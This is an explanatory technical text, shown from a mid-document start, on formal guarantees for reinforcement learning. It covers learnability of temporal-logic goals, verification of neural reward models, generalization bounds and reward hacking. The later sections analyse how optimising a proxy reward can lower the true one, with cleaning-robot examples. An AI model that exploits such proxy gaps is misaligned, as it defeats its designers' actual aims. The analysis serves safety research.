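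Other researchers have found discounted rewards that do work for every LTL formula if the discount factor is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown when learning starts. Alur and colleagues leave open whether any translation avoids this dependence.

### Why "forever" cannot be learned from trials

Suppose a robot has two brakes and uses one of them at every step, forever. One brake never fails, while the other has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each use and causing a collision. Over infinite time, the chance of staying safe is 1 with the first brake and 0 with the second, since (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows. Yet the second brake has about a 90% chance of getting through 100,000 trials without failing, because (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, so the robot will usually have no evidence about which brake is which.

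More trials can still miss rarer failures. Three million trials would have about a 95% chance of revealing a brake that fails once in a million uses, but a brake that fails once in a billion uses would have a 99.7% chance of passing them all.

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that formalizes this difficulty. They use a standard definition of successful learning, *probably approximately correct*, which requires the algorithm to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the unknown probabilities.

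The proof uses two environments that are identical except that the effects of two actions are swapped. Usually neither action changes anything. With probability p, one leads permanently to a good state and the other permanently to a bad one. Until the learner sees one of these rare events, it can only guess which action is the good one. It therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶, that is about 1.6 million, and the number grows without limit as p approaches zero.

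By the theorem, an LTL formula is learnable in this sense only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "No collision in the first 1,000 steps" is learnable, while "never a collision" and "eventually deliver" are not. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm of this kind exists for "always" formulas. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

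Discounted rewards avoid the problem and are learnable because steps far in the future barely count, so a small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small loss. However, they can favour the wrong policy for "always". The long-run average matches "always" but can't be learned with the same guarantee.

These theorems concern learning from samples, so they don't limit proofs that start from a known transition model. Such proofs are, however, sensitive to tiny errors in the model. In an example by Alur and colleagues, changing the model's transition probabilities by any amount, however small, yields a model whose best policy has no chance of staying safe in the original environment.

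Several extra assumptions make learning possible again:

- *A finite horizon.* Over 1,000 steps, the faulty brake fails with probability of only about 0.1%, so confusing it with the perfect one costs little.
- *A known minimum probability.* Suppose the designer knows that any event that can happen at all has a probability of at least 0.001. A brake that could fail would then pass 10,000 trials only about one time in 22,000, so a clean record is strong evidence that it never fails.
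- *A known settling time.* Some algorithms have a guarantee if the designer knows how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

Yang and colleagues also mention weaker goals. An algorithm can report whatever accuracy it achieved, even if that accuracy is too low to be useful, or the formula can use operators whose time horizon ends at random.

The minimum probability is the most useful of these assumptions for a guarantee about "forever", but it has to come from outside the trials, since the trials would miss any rarer failure. The designer of a digital circuit or a board game may know the minimum from the rules, but any minimum is hard to justify for a physical brake.

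### Value functions as certificates

If we have a transition model, we can try to prove that a trained policy satisfies an LTL formula. One way is to find a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. A gambler's money in a casino is an example, since each bet loses a little on average.

The proof for the delivery formula needs an inductive invariant and a function W. The invariant is a set of cell-and-mode pairs that contains the start, has no "crashed" pairs and that the robot can't leave under the policy, so the robot never collides. W gives each pair in this set a number of at least 0. In "waiting", the expected next value of W must be lower than the current one by at least a fixed amount ε. In "delivered", it must not be higher. Since W never goes below 0, it can't keep falling forever, so the robot leaves "waiting" and makes the delivery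 with probability 1.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under a suitable reward, a policy's *value function* V can serve as a supermartingale certificate. V gives the expected return from each state, and many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate it.

Suppose a robot at the door tries to hand over the parcel at each step and succeeds half the time, with no risk of collision. The reward is 1 for every step in "delivered" and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the robot has delivered, its value V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. While it waits, V = 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½V), which gives V ≈ 8.18. The difference W = 10 − V is therefore about 1.82 in "waiting" and 0 in "delivered". From "waiting", the expected next value of W is half of 1.82, or 0.91, so W falls by 0.91 on average and the conditions hold. Dividing 1.82 by 0.91 also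 shows that the robot waits two steps on average.

The theorem extends this to every LTL formula, with one or more such functions per formula, and to infinite and continuous state spaces. It assumes that the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and that the expected time to reach the rewarded states is bounded. One version of the reward requires knowing which states the policy can never leave. A second needs only the formula's automaton to decide which states to reward or penalise, but it discounts only at steps with a nonzero reward, and its rewards must be large enough relative to its penalties.

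The theorem assumes that the policy satisfies the formula, so it doesn't by itself show that a given policy is safe. The proof comes from checking the conditions on W and, as with the earlier certificates, it doesn't matter how W was found. If the handover also carried a one-in-a-million risk of a collision, the check would fail, because the invariant would have to include "crashed", where W would need to keep falling forever. But the check can detect this risk only if the transition model includes it.

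A learning algorithm only estimates the value function, and small errors can break the conditions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an expected wait of up to 100 steps, the first version of the theorem guarantees a drop of only about 0.004 per step, although W can be as large as 100. An estimate that is off by 0.01 could fail the check even if the policy is safe. Abate and colleagues leave open how to correct such errors, and their method doesn't find the invariant.

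The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with walls and a slippery floor, where a move goes in the intended direction two times in three and sideways otherwise. For each of eight formulas, they tested one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. They computed the value functions exactly from the known probabilities instead of estimating them, then checked every state in the invariant. All the satisfying policies passed and all the others failed, in agreement with the model checker PRISM. For the formula "eventually reach b and never enter a hole", PRISM calculated a 45% chance of success for the failing policy. On a continuous state space, the value function would usually be a neural network, and the check would have to cover infinitely many states.

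## Checking a reward function that is a neural network

A reward model has no readable rule, but it is still a fixed formula. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. A statement about all outputs of the formula is as precise as the one about the water tank, and a verifier can try to prove it. This is difficult because the network is large and because the statement is about numbers but has to capture something worth knowing about text.

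### Queries about a network

A query to a neural network verifier usually has the form "for every input in this region, the output lies in this range". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the standard format, VNN-LIB, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The user expresses both the region and the range as inequalities that describe a counterexample.

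A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can specify a region such as "the other aircraft is more than ten kilometres away" and state which outputs are acceptable there.

It is useful to check whether any input to a reward model can score above a ceiling, such as 10, because a ceiling limits how much a policy can gain from a single error in the model. A developer can guarantee the ceiling by design. If the last layer computes 10 × tanh(z), the score stays between −10 and 10 whatever the other layers do. It is also useful to check that the score stays nearly the same when a response changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as spelling, and that the model prefers a given refusal to a given harmful response and to a specified set of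 variants of that response.

The third query compares two scores, so the verifier has to analyze two runs of the same network at once. Most meaningful queries about reward models also compare scores, because training on human comparisons determines only the differences between them. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can express these queries directly, which the old version could not.

### No region for "harmful"

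People would most like to prove that the model ranks every harmful answer below every harmless one. The output condition is easy to write: r(harmless) − r(harmful) > 0. But the input region would need inequalities that hold for exactly the harmful answers, and nobody can write those. If someone could, they could use the inequalities as the reward and wouldn't need a reward model.

The obvious substitutes for a formal definition of "harmful" prove less. A developer can run the model on a list of known harmful answers, but this doesn't cover answers that are not on the list. If a second neural network defines "harmful", a proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both may be wrong about the same answers. Checking every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 pieces.

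Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on facts outside the text. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise how a protein binds. The help is harmless given current knowledge, but it could become dangerous if a new pathogen turned out to rely on a closely related interaction. The set of harmful answers would then change without any change to the text or the network.

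The remaining option is to draw a region around each known example. The competition's safeNLP benchmark does this for sentences. Its designers took sentences from two datasets, one about chatbots disclosing that they are not human and one about medical advice. They produced variants of each sentence by altering characters, words or phrasing, and used a language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every variant into a point in a 30-dimensional space. The task is to determine whether a small classifier correctly classifies every point in the smallest box around each sentence's variants.

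The best verifiers settled all 1,080 queries. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for the other 662, or 61%. Neither result translates directly into a claim about sentences. A box contains many points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to any text, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The classifier also has only about 4,000 parameters, and the queries did not cover Sentence-BERT, which converts sentences into the classifier's inputs. A reward model is usually built in a similar way, as a large language model with a small scoring layer on top, so a proof about the scoring layer alone would leave out nearly all of the model.

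### Exact solving, bounds and splitting

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods. Let

r = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1), where a = x₁ + x₂

and both inputs are between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that r is never negative.

*Exact solving* uses the fact that a ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0. Once the solver fixes which ReLUs are on, the network is linear, and standard methods find its smallest and largest output. Here a is never negative, so the first ReLU always returns a. The second is off when a is at most 1, which gives r = a, and on when a is larger, which gives r = a − (a − 1) = 1. The true range of r is therefore 0 to 1, and the property holds.

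One undecided ReLU gives two cases, which are easy to check, but n of them can give up to 2ⁿ combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. An exact solver has to rule out most of these in large groups rather than one by one.

*Bound propagation* avoids splitting into cases by passing ranges through the network. The sum a lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(a) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(a − 1) between 0 and 1. Their difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is sound because it contains the true one, but it doesn't prove the property. To reach −1, a would have to be 0 in the first ReLU and 2 in the second, which is the same problem as with x − x.

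*Branch and bound* splits the problem when the bounds are too loose, and then computes bounds for each part. Splitting at a = 1 gives two parts:

- If a is at most 1, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is between 0 and 1, so r is between 0 and 1.
- If a is at least 1, the first ReLU is between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so r is between 0 and 2.

In both parts r is at least 0, which proves the property. The upper bound of 2 is still too high, so proving that r is at most 1 would take more splits or better bounds.

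The strongest verifiers get tighter bounds by using a straight line above and a straight line below each ReLU instead of a range. For a between 0 and 2, the line a/2 is never below ReLU(a − 1), so r is at least a − a/2 = a/2, which is never negative. That proves the property without any split. The lower line can be α(a − 1) for any slope α from 0 to 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 − α for r. This bound is 2 when α = 0 and 1, the true maximum of r, when α = 1. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the competition, searches for good slopes and splits only when the lines are still too loose. They usually are in a deep network, because the slack from each layer feeds into the next.

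### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Großmann lists this result among the computational limits on checking AI systems. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But no known algorithm can find a counterexample, or rule one out, in a reasonable time for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

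Verifying a ReLU network can be hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose 1 means true and 0 means false, and one condition of the puzzle is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The expression ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 if this condition fails and 0 otherwise. Adding up one such term for each condition gives a network that outputs 0 exactly when all conditions hold. The inputs could also be fractions such as ½, so the network needs an extra term, x − ReLU(2x − 1), for each input x. Between 0 and 1, this term is zero only at the two ends, so the output can't reach 0 if any input is a fraction. A verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches 0 can also solve the puzzle, and puzzles of this kind are the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

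The competition includes a benchmark of this type with 100 puzzles of up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all of them, although 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations. NP-completeness means that some networks are too hard for any known method, but a particular reward model may not be one of them.

Most reward models are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and the known results for transformers are worse. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position in a text attends to exactly one other position, instead of a weighted mixture of many. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. For a reward model, this means deciding whether any text scores above a threshold. Under standard assumptions, the worst-case time grows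 doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer. The result also holds for fixed-precision numbers, like those in real hardware.

The proof relies on a small transformer's ability to check a very long count. A transformer whose size grows only moderately with N can check a count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 4 billion for N = 5 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for N = 6. The shortest text it accepts may be about that long. A real reward model reads texts only up to some maximum length, so a counterexample can't be longer than that, and anyone who has one can confirm it by running the model once. This limit excludes texts of doubly exponential length but still leaves far too many to try. Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results, which rule out an efficient general procedure but not a proof about one particular model. They also don't show that the problem is undecidable, which would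 mean that no algorithm could solve it, however long it ran.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 24, with 3,373 queries in total, and 13 verifiers took part. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 queries (93.8%). It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 (92.1%), followed by PyRAT with 79.4% and NeuralSAT with 78.2%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

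These shares depend on the choice of benchmarks. Nearly a third of all queries come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. The results for single benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | about 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
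| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on the older problems. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu queries, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 queries with a limit of about two minutes per query.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network in the table, even though VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Each property concerns one photograph and a set of permitted changes to it, which can affect anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. If the changes are small enough, most ReLUs stay on or stay off for every permitted input, and few need splitting. The person who writes the query has to specify the permitted changes. Small changes to pixels are a natural choice because a slightly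 brighter photograph shows the same object. Text has no equally natural small change, since adding the word "not" can turn a harmless answer into a harmful one.

A transformer also contains operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, such as multiplying quantities that both depend on the input and using exponentials to weight each part of the input. The benchmark makes the task easier by using only two or three layers and replacing one common component with a simpler one. Even so, α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of the queries, for changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries. That could be a real advance, but the benchmark probably wouldn't expose a false proof, because it excludes images for which an attack easily finds a counterexample. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

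*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that researchers have so far done little work on verifying transformers. Work on larger language models has begun, for instance with ZonoGPT, a 2026 project by the group behind NeuralSAT. However, a reward model built on a language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times the size of the vision transformers in the competition.

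A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify, for example by penalising loose bounds during training. This lowers accuracy. One such image classifier in the competition gave correct answers 83.5% of the time, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of all its answers were both correct and stable under small changes. On a harder set of images, the figures were 41.2% and 27.8%. Even for networks of this kind, 2,994 out of 60,000 queries were unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

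On the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT gave 94, a count that includes missing counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require a checkable proof with every positive result, like the certificates that some model checkers already produce.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers run it with rounded numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000, because the format can't store 100,000,001. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is therefore 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts first. Two programs that add the terms in different orders can get different scores from the same network on the same input.

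In earlier years the competition's organisers accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" to it. Since 2026 a submitted input has to lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof.

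Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise. It makes the verdicts reproducible, but the reference program also rounds, so a borderline verdict may differ from what the exact formula would give. For a reward model, a developer can avoid most of this problem by proving a margin between scores. If one answer provably scores at least 0.01 higher than another and rounding can shift each score by at most 0.001, rounding can't reverse their order. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but not when it runs on the graphics chips that large networks need.

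### Guarantees from samples

Where a proof is out of reach, a developer can test the reward model on random examples and calculate how often it could still fail. Suppose it ranks n independently drawn pairs of answers correctly, without a single error. As with the faulty brake, a true error rate of p would give such a clean record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

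p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below this value. A clean record on 3,000 pairs thus puts it below 0.1%.

This result requires no access to the network's weights and applies to a model of any size. It also applies to properties that no one can write as inequalities, since people can label each answer as harmful or harmless. But an error rate just below 0.1% allows about a million errors in a billion comparisons, and the result holds only if the labels are correct.

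The bound also applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as the test pairs. If the test uses answers from today's language model, the bound doesn't cover a later model's answers. Training a policy against the reward model also changes the distribution of answers, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

The formula 3/n is valid only for data that played no part in choosing the model. A model with an error rate of 0.2% has about a 1 in 400 chance of ranking all 3,000 pairs correctly, so a developer who tests 400 such models should expect one to pass by luck. Training has the same effect on a much larger scale, since it selects one setting of the weights from a vast number of possible settings because it does well on the training data.

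### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound lets the developer check a model on its own training data by adding a penalty for having used that data to choose it. Before seeing the data, the developer gives every possible model a weight, with higher weights for simpler models. The less weight the chosen model had, the larger the penalty. In one common version, the penalty depends on how many bits it takes to write the model down. At most 2ᶜ models take C bits, so when C is small, there are few models that could fit the data by chance.

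Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to language models trained on rewards from a checking program. Their bound concerns a policy's average reward on new prompts. For rewards between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

reward on new prompts ≥ reward on training prompts − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

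Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of responses sampled for each prompt, and C is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the original model. For example, with their 456,285 mathematics problems, 64 responses to each, δ = 0.05 and a change of 5,000 bits, the penalty is about 0.07, so a model that solves 70% of the training problems would provably solve at least 63% of new ones on average. A change of 74 million bits would give a penalty of more than 8, which makes the bound useless because the reward can't fall below 0 anyway.

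Zhu and colleagues therefore put most of their work into shrinking C. They first trained a "teacher" model in the usual way. They then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting only a very small set of numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. The bound allows this because it depends only on the final model, not on how they found it. On average, the student's changes took up about 1/14,800 as much space as the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance.

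They did this in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries with Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model far too large for any exact verifier. The guarantees were useful, with guaranteed accuracy 9–51% above the original model's and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy.

The bounds hold only if the training prompts are independent samples, the prompts in use come from the same distribution, and the environment does not change between training and use. Zhu and colleagues point out that the bounds fail if the kind of task changes, unless labelled examples of the new kind are available. The bounds also don't establish whether the reward itself is correct. If a program's tests miss a bug, the theorem guarantees only how often new programs will pass those tests, and programs with the bug can still pass.

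*VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) studies *process reward models*, which score each step of a piece of reasoning instead of only the final answer. Formal tools can label the steps of logic problems and machine-checked proofs as right or wrong, and earlier research found that a reward model trained on such labels also improves on ordinary mathematics and language tasks. To bound the model's error on these other tasks, Rahman and Alsharari add up its error on the training steps, the share of wrong labels, the distance between the two kinds of task, and terms for the complexity of the model and the amount of data.

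The weak point is the distance term, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of task give to any set of steps. Steps in a formal proof language look nothing like steps in an English argument, so the set "written in a formal language" has a probability close to 1 for one kind of task and close to 0 for the other. The distance is therefore close to 1, and a bound that allows an error rate of 100% guarantees nothing. The theorem doesn't capture whatever makes the training carry over to English reasoning.

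The reported numbers don't support the bound either. For a distance of 0.30, Rahman and Alsharari report a bound of 0.252, but every term in their sum is at least 0, so the total can't be less than 0.30. They also report inconsistent error rates, about 21% in one table and 7.8% in another. Their list of terms is still a reasonable guide to what a guarantee for a learned reward has to control, but their figures are not evidence that anyone has controlled those terms.

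### Proving that a learned reward is "rational"

Another kind of theorem concerns the form of the ranking instead of particular scores. Economists call preferences rational if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that any two options can be compared, and transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two axioms cover gambles. A reward model satisfies all four if it gives every answer a single finite score and ranks gambles by their expected score. The first two hold because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, and the other two follow from the way averages work.

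This proof is short enough for a proof assistant such as Lean to check easily. It requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds for reward models of any size and after any amount of retraining. But a proof this general guarantees very little. If a bug reversed the sign of every score, the model would prefer the worst answers and still satisfy all four axioms.

Proving that the scores reflect what the annotators want requires assumptions about the data. The standard recipe's formula for annotators' choices assumes that all comparisons reflect a single scale of quality. If that holds and enough comparisons link all the answers, the differences between fitted scores approach the real differences in quality. The assumption can fail when annotators disagree with one another. Großmann cites a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues that standard methods for combining human preferences into a reward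 function can break basic consistency axioms.

Suppose five annotators each compare every pair of three answers, A, B and C, once. Three annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority of three to two prefers A to B and also A to C, and everyone prefers B to C, so the majority's order is A, B, C. But A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7. The best-fitting scores have to reproduce these totals, so they produce a complete and transitive ranking with B first instead of A. The fitted model predicts that an annotator will choose B over A about 58% of the time, when only 40% of them did.

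The axioms can also hide a disagreement. If three annotators rank the answers A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can match all three preferences, and the fitted model gives all three answers the same score. A developer can find these cases by looking for cycles in the comparisons before training replaces them with a single number for each answer.

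## When optimising an approximate reward lowers the true one

Most reward functions, written or learned, are proxies for what their designers want. A designer who can't make the proxy perfect might settle for the weaker guarantee that the return under the true reward never falls when training raises the return under the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for the sets of policies that training usually searches, the only useful proxies with this guarantee are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

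### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and Ĵ(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) but J(π′) < J(π).

A proxy reward and a true reward are *unhackable* over a set of policies if no change from one policy in the set to another is an improvement under the proxy and a loss under the true reward.

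Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true values are [1, 1, 1]. A proxy of [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen. If one set of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy, it leads by at least 1, and counting the kitchen can close that gap by at most 1. The higher-scoring set therefore never has a lower true value, so this proxy is unhackable. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values these at 1 and 2.

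Rounding the values can also be safe or unsafe. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, since any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. So a designer needs fairly precise knowledge of the true values to tell whether a simplification is safe.

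In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Trained policies often choose actions with some probability, and then even [1, 1, 0] is hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has an expected return of 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, its proxy return rises to 1 and its true return falls to 1.

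### Why nearly every pair is hackable

The general proof uses a policy's *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less. Expected return is the sum of reward times visit count over all states and actions. It is therefore linear in the visit counts, meaning that a given change in a count always changes the return by the same amount. For the cleaning robot, the counts are the probabilities x, y and z of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen, so the true return is x + y + z and the proxy return is x + y.

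Suppose the set of policies is *open*, meaning that every policy in it has room for small changes to its action probabilities in any combination. Skalse and colleagues prove that these changes also move the visit counts in every direction the environment allows. Each return is linear in the visit counts, so its direction of steepest increase is the same everywhere. If the proxy and the true reward share that direction, they rank all policies alike, and Skalse and colleagues call them *equivalent*. If the directions differ at all, some small change raises one return and lowers the other.

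We can find such a step by scaling both directions to length 1 and subtracting the true one from the proxy one. For the cleaning robot, this gives

(0.71, 0.71, 0) − (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) = (0.13, 0.13, −0.58).

A cleaning robot can raise its proxy return while lowering its true return by cleaning the attic and bedroom slightly more often and the kitchen much less often. For example, if it starts by cleaning each room half the time and moves to 56% for the attic, 56% for the bedroom and 21% for the kitchen, the proxy return rises from 1 to 1.12 and the true return falls from 1.5 to 1.33.

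The argument fails only if one of the rewards is *trivial*, which means that all policies have the same return, so there is no direction of increase. So on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable. This theorem holds for every transition model with finitely many states and actions. It covers the set of all policies, the set of policies within a small margin of the best proxy return, and the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so neither better training nor less randomness avoids the problem.

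Proving that a useful proxy is unhackable on such a set therefore means proving that it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the true reward has no written definition.

### Finite sets of policies

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as all the policies that never randomise. Skalse and colleagues proved that on a finite set, every reward function can be paired with another non-trivial one so that the pair is unhackable but not equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

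The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. At some point, the difference in expected reward between some pair of policies must therefore be the first to reach zero. The reward at that point turns a strict ranking into a tie but reverses nothing, so it is unhackable. If all the visit counts lie on one line, however, every difference reaches zero at the same moment and the reward becomes trivial. For example, suppose a robot has only one room and three policies, which clean it never, half the time or always. Any reward favours more cleaning, favours less or ranks all three equally, so every non-trivial reward is either equivalent to the true one or its exact reverse.

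The corrected theorem shows that a partner exists, but it may be barely simpler than the original. Skalse and colleagues worked through a case with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. For each ranking of the four policies that some reward can produce, a designer can make two policies tie, but making three tie always makes all four tie. Finding a partner also requires knowing the true ranking.

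### Errors in the transition model

A correct reward doesn't help if the designer has the wrong transition model, as the robot and vase example showed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same kind of definition to this problem. Two transition models are *exploitable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other.

The earlier proof doesn't carry over to two transition models. It compares two linear functions of a policy's visit counts, which are the same for both rewards when there is only one environment. With two models, the same policy has two different sets of visit counts. The return is also not linear in the transition probabilities. If a reward lies behind two doors that each open with probability p, the return depends on p². Finally, the proof for finite sets negates a reward function, but probabilities can't be negative.

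The replacement proof is based on how the return changes with the policy's action probabilities. In a finite environment, the return is always a ratio of two polynomials in these probabilities, so it is smooth and has a gradient at each policy, which gives the direction of fastest increase. If the two models' gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small enough step raises one return and lowers the other, as before. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way throughout an open set. The behaviour of a ratio of polynomials on a small region determines its behaviour everywhere, so the two models must then rank all policies alike.

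Two non-trivial transition models are therefore either equivalent or exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. The same argument gives a new proof of the theorem about rewards.

The result about rewards for finite sets of policies does not carry over to transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one action that earns 1 and one that earns 0. One policy always chooses the rewarded action, another never does, and a third does so in only one of the states. Under any transition model, the third policy's return lies between the other two, so all models rank the policies the same way and are equivalent. Errors in the model are harmless here because they cannot change the ranking. But the example shows that a safe simplification of the model is not guaranteed even when the set of policies is finite and their visit counts do not all lie on one line.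 The paper leaves open what conditions would guarantee one.

### A safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a weaker requirement, that two transition models not be *ε-exploitable*. They are ε-exploitable if some change of policy raises the return by more than ε under one model and lowers it by more than ε under the other. Whether this can happen depends on how far into the future rewards count and how much the models differ.

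Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the *effective horizon*, which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states after the same action. An earlier theorem shows that the return of any one policy differs between the models by at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

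A reversal larger than ε in both models requires at least one policy whose return differs between them by more than ε. If B is at most ε, such a reversal is impossible. Solving for h gives the longest safe horizon:

H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

For ε = 1, the most the system can earn in one step, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with errors of up to 1% is safe for a horizon of 11. A horizon of 101, about ten times as long, requires errors of at most 0.01%, a hundred times smaller.

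No better formula is possible in general. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it breaks down. One action is safe and the other causes a breakdown 1% of the time, but the approximate model swaps the two. With a horizon of 11, choosing the risky action lowers the return from 11 to 10. With a horizon of 100, it lowers the return from 100 to about 50.

The safe horizon is finite for any error above zero, so this result can't support a permanent guarantee. Using it also requires an upper bound on δ, which depends on the choice of world model.

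### From existence to training

These theorems show that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a very high true return. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle do more good by solving climate change, but training it to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce that policy, so missing it poses little danger.

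In the cleaning robot example, whether full training on the proxy can lower the true return depends on the starting policy. The best policies under the proxy [1, 1, 0] always clean the attic and the bedroom, so their true return is at least 2. A robot that starts by cleaning each room half the time has a true return of 1.5, so full training always raises it, even though the true reward and the proxy are a hackable pair. A robot that starts by cleaning the kitchen every time and each of the other rooms nine times in ten has a true return of 2.8, which training may lower to 2.

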